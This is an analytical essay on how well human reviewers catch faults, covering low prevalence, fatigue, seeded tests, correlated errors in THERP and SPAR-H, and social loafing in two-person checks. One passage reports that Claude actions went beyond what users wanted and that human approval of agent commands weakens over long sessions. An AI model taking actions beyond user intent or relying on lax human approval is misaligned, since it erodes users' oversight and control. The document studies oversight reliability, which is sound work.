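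The best evidence from real work comes from a hospital's breast-screening service. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Each test case went to one of 14 radiologists, who learned it was a test only if they tried to file an abnormal report on it. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one sitting of about three hours.

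The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the test. All six readers later found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

Besides the difference in prevalence between the two settings, the radiologists knew that the sitting was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, because no patient depended on the result. Varying prevalence alone would have been hard. Radiologists would notice at once if half the women in a screening clinic had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would require reading thousands of healthy cases.

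It is less clear whether the radiologists only became more lenient in the clinic or also searched less thoroughly. Their false rejection rate was 27% in the sitting and 20% in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance. If *d*′ had stayed at its value in the sitting, about 1.8, a catch rate of 70% would have come with a false rejection rate of about 10%. However, with only 50 healthy cases, leniency could still be the whole explanation.

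### Correcting a test score for prevalence

The bell-curve model used to score seeded tests offers a rough correction. If reviewers become more lenient when faults are rare, *z* of the catch rate falls by the amount that their threshold rises:

*z*(catch rate at work) = *z*(catch rate in the test) − shift.

When prevalence fell from 50% to about 1%, the shift was 0.95 in the laboratory search for tools and 0.65 in the breast-screening clinic. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* gives a similar comparison for baggage. People missed about 20% of threats when there were 20 in 40 bags and about 40% when there were 20 in 1,000 bags, which is a shift of 0.59.

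Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of faults in a test where half the items are faulty. Shifts of this size imply that the same reviewer would catch 63% to 76% of faults in work where only 1% or 2% of items are faulty. If two such reviewers check each item and their errors are independent, the share of faults that both miss rises from 1% in the test to between 6% and 14% in that work.

The correction is smaller if faults are already fairly rare in the test. In the search for tools, the shift was 0.47 when prevalence fell from 10% to 1%, enough to lower a score of 90% to 79%. Few studies have tested prevalence below 1%, so a correction for work with one fault in a thousand items is mostly guesswork.

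### Making faults seem more common

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods that failed to remove the prevalence effect, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled a target did remove the effect, but this method flags an item in every image. When researchers added a second question, about whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect returned.

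Short bursts of frequent targets with feedback have worked better. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested 125 new officers in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* explains that the officers searched three sets of images with few banned objects, then a set with many, then another with few. They did better when there was more to find, and the improvement carried over to the last set. However, bursts increased false alarms in an earlier laboratory experiment, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

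Becker and colleagues had students search 250 displays of L shapes, a tenth of which contained a T. Scattering another 50 displays among them, all containing a T and each followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the Ts in the original displays without measurably increasing false alarms. In later experiments with two kinds of target, the added displays mainly improved detection of the kind they contained. The improvement seemed to come from making that target appear more common, rather than from the feedback.

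Rewards may also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards improved detection of rare targets, although prevalence influenced people more than reward did.

These results complicate testing, because seeded cases also make faults more common. In the experiment with the Ts, the added displays raised prevalence from 10% to 25%. An organisation that seeds cases heavily will improve its reviewers' performance while measuring it. The score will be accurate while the seeding continues, but too high once it stops. It will also be too high for faults that don't resemble the seeded ones.

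### Inserted images and undercover tests

US airports test officers with threat image projection, which adds stored pictures of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, and with undercover testers who carry weapons or fake bombs through security. The inserted images appear during normal work, so they avoid some of the problems of a separate test, but they measure only whether the officer at the X-ray recognises a threat. An undercover test can also reveal failures later in the checkpoint, such as when that officer flags a bag but a colleague searches it and finds nothing.

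Scores on inserted images are also hard to compare over time. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees US airport screening, may replace an image that officers nearly always spot with a harder one, and may adjust one that they often miss. An officer's score can therefore change even if their skill stays the same. In *TSA Should Ensure Testing Data Are Complete and Fully Used* (2016), the US Government Accountability Office found that nearly 14% of airports sent in no results in the 2013 fiscal year, and that the TSA wasn't analysing the results it did receive for national trends.

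Undercover tests have a different weakness, because officers may recognise them. In 2015, the TSA hired a contractor to repeat tests that local staff had been running at 40 airports. Officers did worse on the contractor's tests, and the TSA concluded that the local results had probably been too high.

GAO's *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019) compared tests by local staff with tests by a headquarters team, using about 15,600 tests over 18 months. In all three six-month periods, checkpoint officers detected a smaller share of threats when the testers came from headquarters, and the gap was larger than the TSA's quality standard allowed.

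GAO staff also watched some of the tests. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint during the test. At another, an officer said colleagues often knew about a test because local staff always hid the threat in the same bag. Officers passed every local test GAO watched but failed many of those run by headquarters. Local teams built their own test bags, and some may have been easier than others, which may explain part of the gap. For checked baggage, both sets of results met the TSA's standard, perhaps because those officers don't see who brings the bag.

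Another TSA office takes more precautions. Its testers tell the airport's security director about the test only just before it begins, test several checkpoints at the same time and leave after the first round, because word spreads quickly. The office also discards results from officers who have encountered the same test item before.

The government classifies the detection rates, so the size of the gap is secret and undercover tests cannot be compared numerically with inserted images. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate of up to 95% for baggage screeners, but a figure like this is not necessarily the miss rate of an individual reviewer. GAO notes that undercover tests by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general in 2015 also examined the scanners and procedures. Good Morning America reported that lawmakers called the results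 of a 2017 round poor, although a source said that they were better than two years before.

### Long sessions and habitual approval

Airport officers spend at most 30 minutes at a time on the X-ray machine. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories could not find out where this limit came from and proposed testing whether it was the right one.

The Claude Code test, which Anthropic published to justify making its automatic classifier the default, gives an idea of how much session length could affect catch rates. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat.

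Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so they couldn't learn to expect more. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for, and any extra care this caused would have raised the catch rate.

Because each tester saw one dangerous command, the early and late catch rates also come from different people. Testers who approve everything quickly may get through more prompts, so the late group could contain more careless people even if nobody's attention declined. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when in the session each dangerous command appeared. Even if the decline is real, fatigue may not be the cause, because people also learn from 50 harmless prompts in a row that dangerous ones are rare. A rest would help with fatigue but wouldn't necessarily change that expectation.

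The result doesn't show that a classifier is better than a careful person. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the company's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from ordinary use. The post says that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

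Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic suggests this is because they examine plans more closely. That may be true, but people can also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. Neither rate measures how careful or reliable users are. For example, if 1% of commands are dangerous, users will approve about 97% of commands whether they catch none of the dangerous ones and wrongly reject 3% of the safe ones, or catch all of the dangerous ones and wrongly reject 2% of the safe ones.

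A change in the approval rate is just as hard to interpret. The rise from 93% in Anthropic's earlier post to 97% could mean that users had become less careful or that Claude was proposing fewer bad commands. The rate also covers only the commands that Claude Code asks about. About half of active command-line users have written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts turned off.

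### Less effort as drafts improve

A reviewer may also check less because the work has improved and checking is no longer worth as much time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models someone who checks drafts written by AI. A share *q* of drafts contain an error, and the average time needed to find one is *k* minutes. (Lijo writes this as the Greek letter kappa, which is unrelated to Cohen's kappa.) If there is an error, the chance of still not having found it after *V* minutes is e^(−*V*/*k*). An error takes *R* minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and costs *c* minutes if it escapes. (Here *c* is a cost, not a catch rate.)

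The reviewer should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute of later trouble. At that point,

*q* × e^(−*V*/*k*) × (*c* − *R*)/*k* = 1.

The share of drafts whose errors escape is *q* × e^(−*V*/*k*). Rearranging the equation shows that this share equals *k*/(*c* − *R*), which doesn't depend on *q*. As drafts improve, a reviewer who follows the rule spends less time on each one, and the same share of drafts still gets through with errors. That share starts to fall only when errors are so rare that no checking is worthwhile.

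In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and an error that escapes counts as a loss of 600 minutes. The escape rate is then 5/590, or 0.85% of drafts. If 10% of drafts have errors, the reviewer should check each draft for about 12 minutes and will catch 92% of the errors. If only 1% have errors, the reviewer should check each for less than a minute and will catch 15%.

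If a forecaster measured a 92% catch rate on the worse drafts and assumed it would hold for the better ones, they would expect errors to escape in about 0.08% of the better drafts. The true figure would be ten times as high, even though the reviewer had done nothing wrong.

The rule also assumes that the reviewer cares about all the time lost to an escape, but that time is often someone else's. If this reviewer acted as though an escape wasted only 60 minutes, checking wouldn't be worthwhile even when 10% of drafts had errors. Trusting the drafts too much has a similar effect. A reviewer who believed that 1% of drafts had errors when 10% did would let errors through in about 8.5% of drafts.

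Lijo tested how misplaced trust affects AI reviewers, and notes that the results are not direct evidence about people. The reviewers checked short briefs containing nine figures from company filings, and their instructions gave the cost of each check and of each escaped error. In one comparison, 30% of the briefs contained an error. Reviewers who believed the rate was only 3% checked about seven fewer figures per brief than those who knew the true rate. Errors escaped in 22.5% of the first group's briefs and in none of the second group's.

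When Lijo varied the error rate and stated it truthfully, the reviewers checked either everything or nothing in 96% of reviews, whereas the formula implies that they would reduce their effort gradually.

Evidence about people is more limited. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who use AI agents to write software, most of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some took passing automated tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This fits the economic argument, but interviews can't show how many errors got through.

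### Testing under working conditions

A test that avoids these problems has to run inside normal work, with the usual queue, deadlines and breaks.

1. Add seeded cases slowly enough that prevalence hardly changes, and match the mix of faults found in real work. Stop each seeded case before it can do harm.
2. Make the cases hard to recognise. If local staff create them, have outsiders create some too, and compare the results.
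3. Choose each case's position in the session at random. Record how many items the reviewer has already handled and how long it is since their last break.
4. Report the catch rate as a range, together with the prevalence and workload at which it applies.

Testing each reviewer separately at realistic prevalence takes too long. If 1% of items are faulty and seeded faults double that rate, a reviewer has to review about 6,000 items to see 60 seeded faults. It is more practical to measure the whole pool at realistic prevalence, as Evans and colleagues did, and to compare individuals on a separate test with many faults.

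Suppose reviewers handle 20,000 invoices in six months, of which 1% are faulty. Their employer adds 100 faulty invoices, raising the faulty share to about 1.5%. Half appear at random times in the first hour of a session and half at random times later. The reviewers catch 40 of the 50 early ones and 30 of the 50 late ones. If three-quarters of their real work comes after the first hour, their estimated catch rate at work is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 60%, or 65%. The 95% interval is about 54% to 76%, and it should be wider if a few reviewers account for most of the misses.

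If the same group averaged 90% on a separate test in which half the invoices were faulty, the shift in *z* between the two settings is about 0.9. Applying this shift to individual scores lowers 95% to about 77% and 80% to about 48%. This assumes that everyone's performance shifts by the same amount, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Because luck affects scores on short tests, it is also better to move them towards the group's average before applying the shift.

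For the group as a whole, the range of 54% to 76% means that a single reviewer would miss 24 to 46 faulty invoices in every 10,000 invoices. The separate test would have predicted 10.

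## Allowing for errors that reviewers share

Most of the escape rates so far came from multiplying miss rates, which assumes that reviewers err independently. If two reviewers each miss 35% of faulty invoices, multiplying gives an escape rate of about 12%, but the true rate could be as high as 35% if they tend to miss the same ones. A forecaster therefore needs some idea of how much reviewers' errors overlap.

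### Hard items

Suppose that half of all faults are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 50%. Two reviewers working separately will both miss 1% of the easy faults and 25% of the hard ones, which is 13% of all faults. Multiplying their overall miss rates of 30% would give only 9%.

Multiplying the reviewers' miss rates underestimates how many faults get through, because the faults that one reviewer misses tend to be hard for the next one too. Of the faults that the first reviewer misses, 83% are hard, so the second reviewer misses 43% of them instead of 30%. The underestimate grows proportionally larger with each added reviewer. Three reviewers all miss 6.3% of faults, compared with a forecast of 2.7%, and five all miss 1.6%, compared with 0.24%. After five reviews, almost every remaining fault is hard, and each further reviewer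 catches only about half of those that remain.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked this out for computer programs. Engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote among the results. Eckhardt and Lee defined the difficulty of an input as the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on it. For two versions picked at random,

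probability that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

In the example with easy and hard faults, difficulty has a standard deviation of 0.2, so its variance is 0.04, and adding this to 0.09 gives the 13%. This is Jensen's inequality again, with difficulty in place of skill. The variance is zero only if every item is equally hard, which is rare, so even people who work separately are unlikely to err independently.

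In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood (1996) describes a similar model for hardware. If one of two emergency cooling pumps fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too. In the worst case, every pump fails in a tenth of environments and none fails in the rest, so a second pump is useless. The equivalent for reviewers is a forgery that nobody could detect from the papers in front of them. Littlewood also cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program, in which several faults appeared in many of the versions.

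Eckhardt and Lee had almost no data on difficulty, so they had to try assumed distributions. An organisation that tests its reviewers can do better by giving the same seeded faults to several of them separately. If *x* out of *r* reviewers miss a fault, the share of pairs who both miss it is *x*(*x* − 1)/(*r*(*r* − 1)), and the average over all the faults is the miss rate for pairs. Suppose ten reviewers check four faults, which 0, 1, 3 and 8 of them miss. The average miss rate is 30% for a single reviewer and 17% for a pair. A real test needs far more than four faults, because the result depends heavily on the few hardest ones.

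Training can make reviewers better but also make their errors more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off in software, where debugging improves each version of a program but may make the versions more similar. If training halves the miss rate for easy faults and does nothing for hard ones, a single reviewer's miss rate falls from 30% to 27.5%, but the rate at which both reviewers in a pair miss a fault falls only from 13% to 12.6%.

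### Reviewers who find different things hard

So far both reviewers have found the same faults hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance:

probability that both miss = (first miss rate × second miss rate) + covariance of the two miss rates across faults.

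The covariance is negative if the faults that are hard for one reviewer tend to be easy for the other. Suppose one reviewer misses 10% of arithmetic errors and 50% of legal ones, the other does the reverse, and both kinds are equally common. Each misses 30% overall, but together they miss 5%, less than the 9% expected if their misses were independent.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied both models to people looking for faults. In an experiment on railway signalling, 27 computer science students looked for faults by reading code and 36 by running tests. Each of the two programs contained eight faults of kinds that signalling engineers had made. Readers missed 43% of the faults on average and testers 48%.

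| Pair | Both miss, from multiplying averages | Both miss, calculated fault by fault |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 18.1% | 24.4% |
| Two testers | 23.3% | 30.6% |
| One reader and one tester | 20.6% | 18.9% |

(The calculation counts each person as one of their own possible partners. Without that, two readers miss about 24% and two testers about 30%.)

The best pair was one tester and one reader, although two readers would have looked best to anyone who multiplied the average miss rates. One fault got past 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers, while another got past 81% of the readers but only 28% of the testers.

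Nobody in the experiment worked in a pair, so the figures leave out any influence between colleagues. The finding that mixed pairs miss less than independence would predict is also fragile, because it holds in only one of the two programs. In that program they missed 17.9%, compared with a predicted 21.7%. In the other, they missed slightly more than predicted.

The advantage of mixed pairs over pairs of the same kind is better supported, because it appeared in both programs and has some mathematical support. If two methods miss a fault at rates *u* and *v*, the mixed pair's miss rate, *uv*, is never more than the average for the two unmixed pairs, (*u*² + *v*²)/2, because (*u* − *v*)² can't be negative. A mixed pair can still do worse than the better unmixed pair if one method is much weaker than the other.

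Littlewood and colleagues also tried a shortcut. They sorted the 16 faults into two types and used only the average miss rate for each, which was 70% for one type and 33% for the other. At those rates, two readers would both miss 20.7% of faults, still well below 24.4%, because difficulty also varied within each type. A forecast that only divides faults into "easy" and "hard" is therefore still likely to be somewhat optimistic.

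### Influence, shared assumptions and the THERP formula

Reviewers can also err together because one error leads to another. *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2026) distinguishes this from errors with a shared cause. If two tasks rely on the same confusing procedure, failure at the first doesn't cause failure at the second, but it is evidence that the procedure is bad. But if a crew gets an early diagnosis wrong, the mistake may leave them with less time and more stress, which makes the next task harder.

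Having reviewers check separately can repair a chain in which they influence each other, but it does not remove the causes of error they share. According to Cheng and Mosleh (2025), in *Human Error Dependency Treatment in Human Reliability Analysis*, the root causes often lie in shared organisational or design factors, which researchers have not explored enough.

Human reliability analysts usually put all of this into one number. The standard formula comes from THERP, which Alan Swain first presented in 1962 and completed in a handbook for nuclear power plants in 1983. Boring (2012), in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*, calls it the best-known and most widely used method in the field. Let *k* be the probability that the second person errs when the first person's error has no bearing on it, and let *a* be the degree of dependence. Once the first person has erred,

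probability that the second errs = *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*.

One way to read this is that the second person repeats the first person's error in a fraction *a* of cases and acts independently in the rest. THERP allows five values of *a*.

| Level of dependence | *a* | Second person errs, if *k* = 0.1 | Second person errs, if *k* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Low | 1/20 | 0.145 | 0.051 |
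| Moderate | 1/7 | 0.229 | 0.144 |
| High | 1/2 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The probability that both people err is the first person's error rate multiplied by the second person's error rate when the first has erred. If each has a 10% error rate when working independently, both err 1% of the time at zero dependence and 5.5% at high dependence.

For very reliable people, the level of dependence matters much more than *k*. Two people who each err once in 1,000 times would both err once in a million times if they were independent, but about once in 20,000 at low dependence. Making the second person more careful hardly helps, because the formula's probability that they err when the first person has erred can't fall below *a*.

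Hard items alone can produce a substantial *a*. In the example with easy and hard faults, the second reviewer missed 43% of what the first had missed, compared with 30% of all faults. Solving the formula for *a* gives (0.433 − 0.3)/0.7, or 19%, which is above THERP's moderate level. (When two people have the same overall error rate and *k* is set to that rate, *a* is the correlation between their errors.)

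The five values are guesses. Yang and Park note that they have no documented technical basis and that the handbook recommended revising them once data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years, choosing a level by judging factors such as how close two tasks are in time and place.

Using a fixed *a* also assumes that joint errors become rarer as people improve. Littlewood raises this problem about the beta factor, a similar number that engineers use for hardware. The beta factor is the probability that a failure in one channel comes with failures in the others from a common cause, and estimates from the available data range from 0.07 to 0.4. If common faults are different in kind from ordinary ones, making each channel more reliable may not reduce the common faults. Similarly, the formula with a fixed *a* implies that training that halves each reviewer's careless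 errors would also roughly halve the errors that both make because a form is misleading, but it won't.

Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, object that the formula can break the laws of probability. They use two events with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.04. If those were the miss rates of two reviewers, the second could miss at most 5.7% (0.04/0.7) of the faults that the first missed, since the second misses only 4% of all faults. But the formula puts this share at 8.8% even at low dependence. Their comparison exaggerates the conflict because it compares joint probabilities from THERP with conditional ones, but correcting this doesn't remove the conflict.

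THERP can be defended against this objection because its *k* is the error rate without any dependence, so the second reviewer's overall rate can be higher than *k*. The objection does apply if *k* comes from a reviewer's test score, which is an overall miss rate that already includes the hard items.

Herberger and Boring also point out that THERP has no level for negative dependence, where one person's error makes the other's less likely. The code readers and testers are an example, since *a* would have to be about −17% in the program where they complemented each other.

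*Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) sets out an alternative that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed. The analyst identifies how the first error changes the situation for the second task, rather than choosing a level. The error might use up time, staff or equipment, or leave people with a false picture of events. The analyst then recalculates the second error probability under those conditions. A quicker version gives each change a value and combines the values with *k*. With only one change, this is the THERP formula, with the change's value as *a*. The numbers still depend on judgement, but the analyst has to give a reason for each.

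### Second, third and fourth checkers

SPAR-H, a simplified method that the NRC also uses, adopted THERP's five levels of dependence and added a rule for repeated checks. The operator's error counts as the first failure, and the first checker's failure to catch it counts as the second. If a second checker also fails, the analyst must assume at least moderate dependence. If a third fails, the analyst must assume at least high dependence.

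Suppose each of three checkers would miss 10% of errors if working independently, and nothing links the first checker to the operator. Under this rule, the second checker misses at least 22.9% of the errors the first missed, and the third misses at least 55% of those that remain. All three therefore miss at least 0.1 × 0.229 × 0.55, or 1.3%, of errors, compared with 0.1% if their independent miss rates are multiplied.

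*Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) restated the rule's limits because analysts were applying it too widely. The rule covers only checkers who could catch and correct an operator's action, who stand beside the operator, and whose relationship with the operator makes dependence likely. This could be a pair who know and trust each other and don't use a form for the check. Even then, the analyst can choose a lower level of dependence and document why. The rule doesn't cover two officers who check an invoice separately, though both can still make errors on the same hard invoices.

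Whaley and Kelly attribute dependence between larger tasks to a persistent mistaken mindset. If someone understands the situation but presses the wrong button, a later error is no more likely than usual. If they have misunderstood the situation, they will probably keep making errors until new information changes their mind. A different crew or a long delay doesn't guarantee that the mistake will be corrected, because a whole organisation can share a false belief. New information doesn't help either if people explain it away.

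Whaley and Kelly use the example of an incident at a shut-down reactor, where a relief valve stuck open and about 2,000 gallons of coolant drained away. Operators stopped the leak within 17 minutes. The NRC's analysts considered what would have happened if the operators had not recognised the leak, and whether they would also have failed to pump in more water during the 70 minutes available. Whaley and Kelly argue for zero dependence between the two failures, because the falling water level would have disturbed the cooling pumps and set off alarms.

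That is plausible, but the operators in this scenario may already have disbelieved one set of instruments. The choice of dependence level also has a large effect. If the second failure had a basic probability of one in 1,000, moving from zero to low dependence would make it about fifty times as likely. The argument about the alarms therefore affects the result more than a precise estimate of *k* would.

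Whaley and Kelly also warn against counting the same cause twice. If an analyst has already raised both error probabilities because the crew is under stress, stress is not a reason to add dependence as well.

### Estimating dependence from data

Yang and Park's study, from July 2026, is an attempt to replace the guessed values of *a* with measured ones. They used records of student operators raising a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power, because professional operators made too few errors on the simulator. For each pair of actions, they took the share of students failing the first action who also failed the second, and solved the formula:

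*a* = (that share − *k*)/(1 − *k*).

The data cover eight pairs of actions, with 12 to 16 trials each. The values of *a* range from 20% to 100%, and five are about 50% or higher. All eight exceed THERP's moderate level of 14%.

These values are too uncertain to replace THERP's. Each comes from only one or two trials in which a student failed both actions. For one of the two values of 100%, only one student failed the first action, and that student also failed the second. For the lowest value, five students failed the first action and one of them also failed the second, which gives a 95% interval of about 4% to 62%.

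With so few failures, the method couldn't have produced a small positive value. If five students fail the first action, the estimate must be either zero or at least about 20%. All eight pairs include at least one double failure, so if Yang and Park left out pairs with none, the list makes dependence look stronger than it was.

The second weakness is *k*, which Yang and Park set at 0.001, a standard SPAR-H value. They reasoned that earlier actions might already have affected every action in the experiment, so they couldn't get an error rate free of dependence from the data. But between 6% and 33% of the students failed the first action in each pair, so 0.001 is unrealistically low as a basic error rate for them. In one pair, 53% of those who failed the first action also failed the second, which gives an *a* of 53% when *k* is 0.001. But a third of all students failed that second action, and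 if *k* is 0.33, *a* falls to 30%.

Yang and Park also used a regression to look for features that predict dependence. Dependence was higher between actions in the same area of the control display and between actions involving the same type of task. The regression explained 37% of the variation. Its significance levels imply more than 40 observations, so it must have used data beyond the eight pairs listed. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary and are adding data.

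### Skill spread that looks like dependence

The students also differed in skill, which could produce positive values of *a* even if no action affected another. As with the technicians in the common rate adjustment, an error is evidence that the person is error-prone. Suppose half of a group err 2% of the time and half err 18% of the time, for an average of 10%. If each person's errors are independent, those who err on one task err on the next 16.4% of the time, or (0.02² + 0.18²)/2 ÷ 0.1.

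An analyst who compared 16.4% with the average of 10% would calculate an *a* of 7%, above THERP's low level, even though the first error had no effect.

A larger skill spread could account for much of what Yang and Park found. If half the students failed each action 5% of the time and the other half 45% of the time, a quarter of all students would fail the first action, and 41% of those would also fail the second. With *k* at 0.001, that would appear as an *a* of 41%.

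As with chain success, this effect belongs in a forecast if the same unknown person does both tasks, or if two equally skilled people do them. If the second person is chosen at random from the pool, the right figure is 10%, and an *a* estimated from people working alone would make the forecast too pessimistic. An analyst who has already made Lewis and Stine's common rate adjustment for skill would count this effect twice by adding an *a* that includes it.

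Having several reviewers separately judge the same items can help to tell the causes apart. If a reviewer who misses one fault is more likely than average to miss an unrelated one, skill varies. If several reviewers miss the same fault more often than their individual miss rates would predict, difficulty varies. Any further rise in joint misses when the second reviewer can see the first one's verdict is due to influence.

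### Minimum values for joint errors

Even after adjusting for dependence, an analyst who multiplies four or five small probabilities can get an answer such as one in a billion. Few people believe that any group is so reliable. In 2005, the NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* suggested that the combined probability of all the human errors in an accident sequence should not be below about one in 100,000 without justification. It gave a heart attack as an example of the sort of event that models leave out.

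Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, describe the dispute that followed. They think the number may have been meant to prompt analysts to look for overlooked dependence, but many treated it as an absolute limit. Some later guidance relaxed it to one in a million. Neither figure has a particular technical basis.

Supporters of a minimum have good reasons. Risk models discard very unlikely sequences, so an analyst who wrongly assumes independence can cause the model to drop an important sequence before anyone reviews it. Models also leave out illness, poor safety culture and other causes that could affect every step. Presley and colleagues cite a review of 35 events at nuclear plants, most of which involved six to twelve failures that were not significant individually. Common sources included poor command and control, inadequate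 procedures and known problems that nobody had fixed.

The main technical objection to a uniform minimum is double counting. Suppose a model assigns two accident sequences the minimum probability of one in 100,000 each, only because a crew member might have a heart attack. The model adds them to get two in 100,000, but the same heart attack accounts for both, so the correct total is one in 100,000. A uniform minimum also gives the same probability to a sequence with two chances of recovery as to one with five, which hides the value of the extra chances. It also doesn't help the plant identify what to improve.

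Presley and colleagues recommend leaving the minimum out of the main estimate, then repeating the calculation with it. If the decision stays the same, the analyst records the result and stops. If it changes, the analyst examines the sequences responsible and asks what could actually make every step fail. This seems the best way to use the minimum, since so little evidence supports it.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), where Presley worked, had published practical guidance on minimum values in 2010. Slides from EPRI (2026) describe a method that builds dependence into the risk model. It models known causes of dependence, such as a shared procedure, as separate events and uses a joint minimum only for unknown causes.

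Presley and colleagues' test also works for review chains, but the nuclear minimum is too low to be useful for most of them. Suppose three officers each miss 2% of faulty payments, and 50 faulty payments arrive each year. If their errors were independent, all three would miss eight in a million faulty payments, so one would get through every 2,500 years. Raising that rate to the nuclear minimum of one in 100,000 only shortens the interval to 2,000 years. But if 1% of faulty payments rest on a forged document that all three officers trust, one will get through about every two years, however carefully the officers check the rest.

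The organisation's own tests can help it set a more realistic minimum for the joint miss rate. If 300 seeded faults have gone through review and none got past all three officers, the joint miss rate could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 seeded faults, and the result would still apply only to faults like the seeded ones.

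## Checking whether a second reviewer adds anything in practice

Estimates of how many errors get past two reviewers usually start from catch rates measured while each person worked alone. People may check less carefully when they know a colleague has already looked at the item or is about to. Psychologists call this reduced effort on shared tasks social loafing. It lowers catch rates, so a second reviewer can add less than expected even if the two tend to miss different errors.

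Hazardous industries rely heavily on two-person checks. *Check Mate*, by Watson and Sides, observes that people trust these checks despite a lack of evidence. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, by McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), found only nine studies outside healthcare: two on aviation, three on chemical manufacturing and four on proofreading or visual search. It reports that two people were no better than one at detecting errors in any of the nine. The results of the individual experiments are more mixed than that and seem to depend on how the pairs worked.

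### Two people watching the same system

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin ran several of these experiments using a simulated chemical plant control room. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), 36 people, nearly all students, did three tasks at once for 48 minutes. One task was to check an automated system's diagnoses by clicking on two readings for each diagnosis. Some participants did all three tasks alone. Others shared the checking with a partner at another workstation and knew that only the team's result would count.

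People working alone fully verified 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average. People with a partner each verified 85, and 125 were verified by at least one of the two partners. The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can fully cancel the benefit of a second person. That seems too strong. Teams left 40% fewer diagnoses unverified than people working alone (19 versus 32), and a real gain of that size could easily fail to reach significance in a study of 36 people. But the teams' advantage came mostly in the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone became more thorough and people with partners became less so. The automated system also never made a mistake, so the experiment measured effort rather than errors caught.

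*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reported two experiments that did include failures. People with a partner found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and two partners together found no more than one person alone. People who had a partner but expected feedback on their individual performance checked about as carefully as people working alone, and their teams found more failures than one person did. An earlier experiment with 46 people, reported in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013), also found that expecting individual feedback reduced loafing.

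A loss of 25% doesn't always cancel the gain from a second person. Suppose someone working alone catches a share *c* of faults, and having a partner cuts each person's catch rate by a fraction *L*. If their misses are independent, the pair catches 1 − (1 − (1 − *L*)*c*)² of the faults, which is more than *c* only when

*c* < (1 − 2*L*)/(1 − *L*)².

If loafing lowers each person's catch rate by a quarter when they work as a pair, adding a second person helps only if each would catch less than 89% alone. Two people who would each catch 60% alone catch 70% as a pair, compared with 84% without loafing. Two people who would each catch 95% alone catch only 92% as a pair. If loafing halves each person's catch rate, a pair never does better than one person working alone.

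Loafing is therefore most likely to cancel the benefit of a second check when the reviewers are already good. The formula also implies that, unless people working alone in the 2018 experiments caught nearly nine in ten failures, either the partners tended to miss the same ones or the teams had an advantage too small to detect.

### One reviewer after another

In most approval chains, people review an item in turn, and the second reviewer may or may not see the first one's verdict. Cymek and Manzey (2022) tested both arrangements in two experiments where people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other jobs. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises the results. The first checkers kept up their effort in both experiments, and so did the second checkers when they could not see the earlier verdicts. When the second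 checkers could see the verdicts of a highly reliable partner, they checked much less and detected fewer defects, and they didn't put the effort they saved into their other work. In both experiments, pairs found more defects than people working alone.

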